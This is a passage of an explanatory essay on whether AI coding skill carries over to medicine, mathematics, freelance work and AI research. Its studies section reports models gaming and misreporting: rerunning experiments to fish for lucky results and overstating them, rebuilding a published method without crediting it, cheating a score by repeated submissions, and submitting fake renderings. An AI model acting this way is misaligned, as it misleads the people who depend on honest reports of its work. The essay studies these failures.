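An employer who hires someone for their excellent exam results relies on the general factor. The exam covers only a small part of the job, but people who do well on it tend to do well at the rest. Assuming the same of a model is much riskier. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that language models now beat the average person on IQ tests, and that nobody should conclude from this that they have human-level general intelligence. Skill at IQ puzzles may go along with broader abilities in people, but it need not in AI. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, so a silly mistake doesn't prove a lack of intelligence either.

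Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that anyone can rank all intelligent systems on a single scale, because there is no neutral way to decide how much each ability should count. Epoch's first component summarizes the models quite well in one number, but that number depends on which benchmarks people chose to build. A collection with more nursing and less mathematics might rank the models differently.

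In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared AI models to a student who wants to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorizing every technique. He expected another student, who practises for about 100 hours and also does very well, to have the better career. He said that models are an even more extreme case than the first student, because developers gather every competition problem they can find, create more, and train the models on all of them.

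This is partly a selection effect. The second student did so well after only 100 hours of practice because she was already brilliant. Similarly, a model's coding score is weaker evidence of its other abilities the more coding practice the model has had. This would be true even if some of the benefit of the 10,000 hours of practice had carried over to other skills.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described two ways an AI could be superhuman at something narrow, such as writing very fast code for graphics chips (GPUs). It might be as if the AI had a weak, specialized AI attached to it. The specialist would write the GPU code without drawing much on the main AI's other knowledge, and what it had learned would be of no use elsewhere. Or the skill might be integrated with the AI's other abilities. The AI would then write fast GPU code because it had learned clever general strategies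 as well as specific tricks, and it could apply those strategies in a very different field with a tiny amount of practice.

Greenblatt's description suggests a way to test whether a model's skill at GPU code is merely attached or is integrated with its other abilities. If it is attached, a developer should be able to copy it into a small model that is weak at everything else. If it is integrated, the small model would either be much worse at GPU code or have to become quite capable in general.

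He thought the models of the time were much closer to the attached picture for most of their skills, especially those they had practised most, such as competitive programming. He also thought they were moving towards integration as they improved, and would be much closer to it by the time AI could do virtually all human mental work. His evidence for this shift was thin, as he more or less acknowledged. It was mainly a broad impression of how much newer models improved at tasks they had not trained on, and one critic objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew which tasks its models had trained on. For example, OpenAI's o3 was remarkably good at working out where a photograph was taken. Training a model to do this seemed strange, but would have been easy using web photographs that include their location.

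Andrew Ng, who teaches and writes about machine learning, reaches a similar view by looking at how developers work. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he agrees that language models are far more general than earlier AI because they learned from the web, which covers almost everything. But he says progress became piecemeal once developers had used most of the web. To improve a model in a niche of health care, they may have to find or generate a lot of data on it and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People need far less practice, and Ng thinks this may be because they learn continuously from feedback or take in images and sounds better. He still expects rapid progress because many small improvements add up.

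### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The human training studies mostly tested short courses taken by people who already had a lifetime of other learning. A model's training is all the learning it has ever done, and a developer can devote a large part of it to code. The experiments on models therefore deserve much more weight than the human studies, even though those models are small.

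Developers can also train a model on thousands of fields at once, whereas a person who spends ten years becoming a surgeon can't spend the same ten years becoming a tax lawyer, and so depends on whatever skills carry over. Training this broadly makes transfer less necessary, but it doesn't show that more transfer occurs, and gains that come this way fit the contingent world. Epoch quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who called it a trillion-dollar question how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning covering as many tasks as possible in training.

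Every new surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning, while a developer can train a model once and run a million copies. Greenblatt counts this among the advantages that could make up for poor integration of skills. It could be worth spending a hundred million dollars to teach a model a specialty that only a few thousand people practise, though nobody would spend that on one student. Copying makes Ng's laborious process affordable, but the process still takes as much work, and each copy has the same gaps as the original.

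Models can also learn from their prompts. If a law firm includes five of its old contracts with a request, a model can often imitate their structure without further training. Here the model seems to learn quickly from a few examples, as Sutskever's second student does. A developer then doesn't need to build a training environment for every firm, or perhaps for every small branch of law.

How far this goes is uncertain. Ng notes that models still struggle to write in certain styles that many editors could pick up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience. Early results suggest they struggle to do so. Imitating a contract is also easier than learning from one's own mistakes, because the prompt contains an example of a good answer.

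So the comparison with people doesn't show that models can't become broadly capable, since developers can train for breadth directly and spread the cost over every copy. It is a better reason not to infer one of a model's skills from another. This caution matters most where training for breadth is hardest, as in choosing a research direction and much of management.

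## Can an AI that writes software use it to do other experts' work?

A model can do part of a doctor's work by writing programs (the tool route), or its developers can train it on medical cases as they trained it to fix bugs (the method route). Neither route depends on coding practice improving other skills, so the weak evidence for direct transfer from coding to medicine or law doesn't count against them.

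### A coding agent with a medical question

Suppose a patient on five drugs develops a tremor, and the hospital wants to know whether one of them, propranolol, causes tremors. It gives a coding agent a folder of anonymized records. The agent checks what the files contain, then writes a script that counts tremors among people who take the drug and people who don't. The script crashes because one clinic writes its dates differently. The agent reads the error message, corrects the line, reruns the script and checks that the totals add up. It would go through the same loop to fix a bug.

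Programming covers only part of each step:

| Step | What programming supplies | What medicine has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records | Opening files, matching patients across them | Knowing that "shaky hands" in a nurse's note may mean a tremor |
| Write the script | Counting and statistics | Choosing which patients to compare |
| Check the output | Finding missing rows and impossible dates | Noticing a result that makes no medical sense |
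| Revise | Changing the code | Working out what was wrong with the comparison |
| Report | Charts and tables | Judging whether anyone's treatment should change |

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients on propranolol have a tremor on record, compared with 2% of everyone else. The agent's script could run without errors, get every total right and pass any ordinary software test, but the agent would still be wrong to conclude that propranolol causes tremors, because doctors often prescribe it to treat them. If the agent leaves out the 185 patients whose tremor came before the prescription, it finds that only 15 of the other 815, or under 2%, developed one.

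A current model has probably learned what propranolol is for from the large amount of medical text used in pretraining. If so, the code only had to turn that knowledge into an answer. Writing software therefore helps most where a model already has enough knowledge to identify the right question and the slow part is searching or calculating.

### Proofs written as programs

Mathematics is the strongest case so far. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A model that writes a proof in Lean is therefore also writing software.

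Coding skill mattered most clearly in the case of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Mathematicians began working together in 2024 to translate the proof into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude finished the job in 11 days, largely on its own, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform Claude used, describes an arrangement much like a big software project, in which the platform keeps a tree of statements, tracks which ones depend on which, and lets agents work on different parts in parallel. By November, a newer model had done the same job in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though a finished version existed by then.

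But Claude had a known proof to work from, while the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, had none. The hypothesis is that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some easy ones, lie on a single line. If so, mathematicians would know a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

In August 2026, Claude raised the proven minimum share of these points that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude worked in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and tried 650 ideas that failed before it coordinated about 60 subagents. The people involved gave it little direction. After an unsuccessful first run, employees told it to "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Anthropic says Claude wrote up the result as a paper, which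 two of the company's mathematicians examined while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

One of those mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the whole hypothesis on November 20, as 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Claude over about six weeks, and he contributed substantially himself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge says he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the search to the right counterpart in the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", for example by suggesting how many times the argument should repeat one of its central constructions.

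*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how a proof of 17 million lines was certified almost at once, though nobody could have read it in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Two more tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the same as the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main Lean library. This comparison was essential because a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement, which requires knowledge of number theory.

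Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks found no errors, but his 265-page draft explanation still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. A 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25 also passed his checks. It is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original, so the original's length mostly reflects how much Lean Claude can write rather than how much the proof needed.

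People did more of the checking for another result that month. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a way to find one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented such an algorithm. Older methods were already so close to this speed that the improvement hardly matters in practice, but it settles a famous question. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

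### Why mathematics fell so fast

Coding skill explains the Fermat result fairly well, since the main task was to translate known mathematics into an enormous program. It explains the new ideas in the other results less well. If coding skill were enough, the best coding models should also have been the best at mathematics, but most generations of Claude did better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores predicted.

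Outsiders can't be sure, but the ideas probably came more from direct training on mathematics than from coding skill, which let the models organize long searches and write out the results. To separate the two effects, a company would have to train a copy of a frontier model on code but not on mathematical problems and see what it could prove.

Automatic checking supplies the reward during training, lets a model discard a bad idea during a search before building on it, and convinces other people of the result afterwards. The spanning-tree result shows that automatic checking isn't strictly necessary for convincing others, though three experts then had to check the result themselves.

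The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". This is a strong version of the method route. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible because Yudkowsky's claim covers only work that can be definitely tested, and a wedding plan can't be.

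Theoretical physics gives an early example of the difficulty. On November 25 a Stanford physicist posted a paper, crediting GPT-6 Astra, that claims to give a quantum theory of gravity. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) argues that the paper comes nowhere near one, because it sidesteps or assumes away the problems that stalled the same approach in the 1980s. Oppenheim has a rival theory, so he isn't a neutral judge. No program can settle the matter in a day, so other physicists will have to read the paper and argue about it.

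### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on much more varied work. Freelancers supplied its 240 projects, which are of a kind clients pay for, such as architectural drawings, animated videos and product designs. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

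In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking required looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a new high of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Early reports gave 16.1% because the evaluators had tested only 218 of the projects by then. In November, Anthropic reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which was more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

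It is hard to say how much of this comes from coding. The Index leaves out back-end software development, and writing code is the main task in only a small share of the projects. An agent can still use code as a tool, such as by writing a script that builds a 3D model. In the original tests, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. This is the closest comparison to a test of whether using code as a tool helps, but the scores represent only about four projects and two projects.

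新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, describes another change, in which a second agent plays a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts the work or the money runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while the other new models had $50. The loop resembles what a coding agent does with a set of tests, except that the second agent can misjudge the work. The higher scores therefore reflect better models, more money and a way of working that developers also use for software, and the totals can't show how much each contributed.

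The same report adds that projects that take people longer aren't reliably harder for AI on the Index, although they are in programming. This is a reason not to use METR's chart of software tasks to predict what will happen to freelancers.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

The results of Microsoft's study of diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, depended even less on software. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

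According to a 2025 version of the study, the doctor or AI begins with a short summary of the patient. A language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. At the end, another model compares the proposed diagnosis with the published one. MAI-DxO makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors who together list likely diagnoses, choose tests, look for mistakes and watch the cost. In that version, the panel got about 80% of diagnoses right using OpenAI's o3 model. Without the panel, o3 got about 79% right, but its tests cost more than three times as much. Most of the diagnostic skill evidently came from the general model.

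The task doesn't require writing a program, and o3's training included so much medicine that its practice at debugging isn't needed to explain the result. The study is good evidence that AI can match experts at a demanding part of their work, but almost no evidence that coding is the reason. The scores also make doctors look worse than they are, because patients with such rare illnesses usually end up with specialists, and doctors can't examine a case file as they would a patient.

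### What a field needs before a model can practise it

The Microsoft study does show how to turn part of medicine into something like a coding problem. Each case has a definite answer, and a computer can run the consultation thousands of times. For the method route to work as it did for code, developers need many tasks, a cheap and reliable way to grade attempts, and quick results.

Grading is usually the hardest of these. The Nemotron coding agent made 64 attempts at each of 16 problems in every training step, so each step needed 1,024 grades. Human graders for the Remote Labor Index averaged 11.4 minutes per evaluation. At that rate, grading one training step by hand would take about 195 hours, or 584 hours with three judges per attempt, and training takes many steps. Software tests can grade that many attempts in parallel without supervision.

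Here is roughly how four other fields compare with software:

| Field | Supply of tasks | Grading | Wait for the real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Vast public archives of bugs and fixes | Run the tests | Seconds or minutes |
| Law | Many published judgments, but most advice is confidential | A program can confirm that a cited case exists; a lawyer must judge the argument | Months or years, if a dispute arises at all |
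| Medicine | Many records, behind privacy rules | Compare a diagnosis with a biopsy or the later course of the illness | Days for some diagnoses, years for many treatments |
| Laboratory science | As many experiments as the laboratory can afford | Measure the result | Hours to months |
| Management | Few decisions, and no two quite alike | Experts often disagree | Years, with many other causes involved |

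The differences within a field can be as large as those between fields. In medicine, for example, diagnosis suits this kind of training much better than long-term treatment does, because a record of what happened to one patient doesn't show what another drug would have done. In laboratory science, experiments provide a reliable way to grade a model's answers, but the model can't run a thousand cell cultures as cheaply as a thousand programs unless a good simulation exists. Management is the worst fit, because a manager who reorganizes a company never finds out how the old structure would have performed and can't go back and try again.

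Coding agents should make some of this cheaper. They can write an imitation of a hospital's records system, fill it with invented patients and reset it after every attempt. They can also produce tasks with known answers. To train a model on contracts, for example, an agent could take a sound contract, change one clause so that it contradicts another, and reward the model for finding the contradiction. But the model would be practising on planted errors, and might get worse at finding the ones lawyers actually make. For harder questions, such as whether a clause is wise, software can present the problem repeatedly without supplying the correct answer.

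### Training without an exact check

Where no exact check exists, developers can have another model do the grading. It often works from a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. If item *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for the tremor case might give a lot of weight to asking when the tremor began and a little to explaining the advice clearly.

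Training a model with rubrics can work. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, grading its answers with rubrics written by a stronger model. Its score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, was up to roughly 30% higher than when the grader gave each answer only an overall mark. But HealthBench also uses a model and rubrics to grade, so some of the gain may come from learning what earns high marks from such graders.

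That worry is serious because work can satisfy a rubric without being good. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but abandoned them because a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Epoch AI found something similar with its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on average, but that newer models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

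AI graders also tend to be generous. When the Center for AI Safety tried them on the Remote Labor Index, 新智元 reports, they put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the human figure and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. If a grader passes *k* times as many projects as it should, then even if it passes every good one, the share of its passes that are mistakes is:

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

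For Opus 4.8, that is about 60%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could tell. An AI model in training would have earned a reward for the fakes. Still, the graders ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, and reinforcement learning can make progress with a flawed grader as long as better attempts usually score higher.

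The trouble grows as training continues. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2022 by letting one large grading model stand in for human judgement and training smaller graders to imitate it. They then trained a language model to please a small grader and kept track of what the large one thought. Its score first rose and then fell, following this curve:

$$Q(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

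Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model from where it started, and α and β depend on the grader. The true score peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β – 1</sup>, while the small grader's marks keep going up. Larger graders did better, but a developer who looks only at the grader's marks can't tell when to stop training. In law or medicine, the developer would have to pay lawyers or doctors to check samples of the work throughout training, and use what they find to correct the grader.

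## Can strong coding models carry out a research project from start to finish?

AI research should be one of the easiest fields for a coding model to enter, since so much of the work is programming. If coding skill isn't enough for a model to complete a whole AI research project, it probably isn't enough in medicine or law either. The acceleration route would also be slower, since people would still have to do part of the research.

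In four studies from 2026, agents worked on research problems with little human help. They outperformed experienced researchers in two and clearly failed in the other two.

### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can make a discovery that people have already made but the model hasn't read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (the equivalent of running one chip for 3,000 hours), a strong existing technique to improve on, and no internet access. Epoch then compared their improvements with the one in a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

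SDPO addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores each attempt only as a whole. When a program crashes, the error message often shows which part was wrong, but the reward doesn't. According to *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, SDPO shows the model such feedback so that it can better predict what each next word should have been. Training then moves the predictions the model makes without the feedback towards these.

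Neither agent found this idea or anything as good. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only what fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

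Both models reported more than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of the luckiest results. Training is partly random, so the same method scores a little differently each time. If its scores average μ with a standard deviation of σ, the best of *n* runs will on average be:

$$\text{best of } n = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

For normally distributed scores, *c<sub>n</sub>* is about 0.6 for two runs and 1.5 for ten. A useless method can therefore appear to beat the baseline if it gets ten runs and the baseline gets one.

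The transcripts show that both models knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on.

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't say so, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

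This test is demanding and covers only one paper. SDPO was chosen after it had already worked, whereas most machine learning ideas don't work. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might well have failed too, but the comparison doesn't show how often that would happen. *ResearchGym* applied a similar design to five papers, removing each paper's method but keeping its data and scoring code. It found a sharp gap between what an agent based on the older GPT-5 could do and what it did reliably. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

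### Answering an unpublished question

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to raise, but many research questions don't come with one. As part of a project named CRUX, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed "shadow evaluations" to test agents on such questions (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and it couldn't look up the findings because they were unpublished. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the result.

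One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector for distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. Distribution shift occurs, for example, when a model trained on one hospital's patients is used on another's. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for operating agents. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional money for chips, and full web access.

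| Criterion | Personas paper | Distribution-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. This was a surprise, because nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders were also impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ones.

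The agents did much worse once those hypotheses ran into trouble. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- **Judgement about what a good paper needs.** The agents tested ambitious ideas on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, then presented the failures of these weak tests as findings.
- **Creativity in response to criticism.** Faced with an objection to an experiment's design, they mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
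- **Backtracking.** The agent working on distribution shift rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach and instead argued that no such detector could exist.
- **Awareness of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- **Following instructions.** One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

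Across fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer that came with the system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. In the personas project, for instance, both complained that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviews mixed serious faults with many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this tool can't be trusted by itself, and that a lack of computing power isn't what holds automated research back.

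Kirgis and colleagues point out that, because both papers were bad, the AI reviewers might have been judging quality well or might simply reject everything. If the reviewers can recognize a bad paper, developers could in principle use them to reward better ones.

The low scores may be somewhat too harsh. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon. But the AI reviewers, which had no such stake, found many of the same faults.

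The software around the model could also have caused some of the failures, and two thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought this was possible. To check, the researchers repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Sol found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Sol also differed in spending its $3,000 in about two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its other failures were similar to Opus's. The researchers couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have held Fable 5 back in Epoch's test.

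The projects did produce a small finding that interested the graders. It bears on the experiment in which training a model on insecure code made it hostile in general. When the agent trained a model only on the style of misaligned answers, the misbehaviour didn't spread in that way.

### Where agents beat researchers

Both successful studies come from Anthropic, which makes the agents involved. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A small "teacher" model labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and often gets them wrong. The challenge is to train a larger "student" on these flawed labels so that it does nearly as well as it would with correct ones. The score is the performance gap recovered:

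$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{weak}} - T}{S_{\text{true}} - T}$$

Here *T* is the teacher's accuracy, *S*<sub>weak</sub> is the student's accuracy after training with the teacher's help, and *S*<sub>true</sub> is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.23 means the student reaches 64.6% with the teacher's help, and a score of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

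In the study, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days. The agents ran for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared what they learned on a forum. The researchers had given each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents settled on a few approaches such as self-training, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

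The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. This let them tune their methods to the test, and sometimes cheat. For example, an agent could change its answer to one question and resubmit everything. If the score went up, the new answer was right. None of the researchers had foreseen the tricks the agents used.

The best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding after some adjustment of its settings, so the gains weren't all due to cheating. A second method worked for mathematics but not for code. When the researchers tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents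 were working with.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours developing ways to train a small open model out of it. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents were trying to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks:

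$$\text{score} = \left( \prod_{b=1}^{K} \frac{s_b - s_b^{0}}{1 - s_b^{0}} \right)^{1/K}$$

Each fraction is the share of the gap that the method closes on benchmark *b* between the untrained model's result, *s*<sub>b</sub><sup>0</sup>, and a perfect result. Because the formula multiplies these shares, a method can't score well if it neglects one benchmark. If it closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps, the ordinary average is 55% but the score is 32%.

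The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held for models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial with a far stronger model, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model came close to the released version's scores on the same ten failures.

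For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

But the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so it benefits from luck, as the reruns in Epoch's test do. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer one would let the researchers spend the same two days revising their ideas with the same chips.

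However the results are interpreted, the agents cost much less than the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents each working the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't help either. They did about as well as agents that chose their own ideas, even when the researchers' ideas were varied. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, starting agents in different directions had helped a lot. The difference could be because the later agents were based on a newer model or because they began by reading a shared survey of earlier methods.

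### What the successful studies had in common

Both successes had a clear score, short experiments and a problem that other researchers had already studied. This is how the four studies compare:

| Study | Clear score | Length of experiments | Known problem | Who designed the test | What the agents had to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | Yes | Under 2 hours | Yes | Researchers | A week's tuning of older methods |
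| Ten failures | Yes | About 30 minutes | Yes | Researchers | Ideas nobody had tried out |
| InnovationEval | Yes | Probably much longer | Yes | Researchers | A finished, published method |
| CRUX | No | Up to 9 hours or more | Partly | The agents | The standard of a top conference |

A clear score and a known problem evidently aren't enough, because InnovationEval had a clear score and developers have been working on better post-training for years. Short experiments may matter more. Testing a fix for flattery takes only half an hour on one chip, so an agent has time to try many bad ideas. SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, where a single run usually takes far longer.

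The three studies with a score all measured progress as the share of a gap closed, but the gaps were also very different. Closing 82% of the distance from an untrained model to perfect honesty on a benchmark may be easier than closing 15% of the distance from a strong training technique to a better one. Agents as capable as those in Anthropic's studies could therefore have done badly on Epoch's test. With only four studies that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

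The CRUX results point to another difference, in who designed the test. A distribution-shift detector can be scored, for example by the percentage of shifts it catches. But the CRUX agents had to decide which datasets to use and what would count as success, and this is where they went most wrong. In the Anthropic studies, people had done that work beforehand. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their datasets difficult to cheat on, and Chen and colleagues validated each benchmark before using it. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark instead of several, the improvements didn't generalize.

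Testing ideas with small experiments first seems to have helped agents in one setting and hurt them in the other. Wen and colleagues praise their agents for testing each hypothesis this way before committing to a full training run. The CRUX agents did much the same, but they chose their data badly, so their results were a poor guide to the real question and they threw out their most promising ideas early on.

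Results from a later benchmark, FrontierML, fit this explanation, though the evidence is thin. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, agents get 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning problems, and have to come up with their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target. To find out how much test design matters, researchers could repeat the CRUX projects and give half the agents the original authors' datasets and measurements. If those agents did much better, the ability to design the test would be a large part of what the others lacked.

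People could keep designing the tests and leave the rest to agents. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Some improvements to AI suit this arrangement very well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's essay about the CRUX study, predicts quick progress in making AI systems more efficient, because speed is easy to measure, but doubts that such improvements would add up to explosive progress. But Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the research at leading companies is open-ended.

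### Coding, judgement or honesty?

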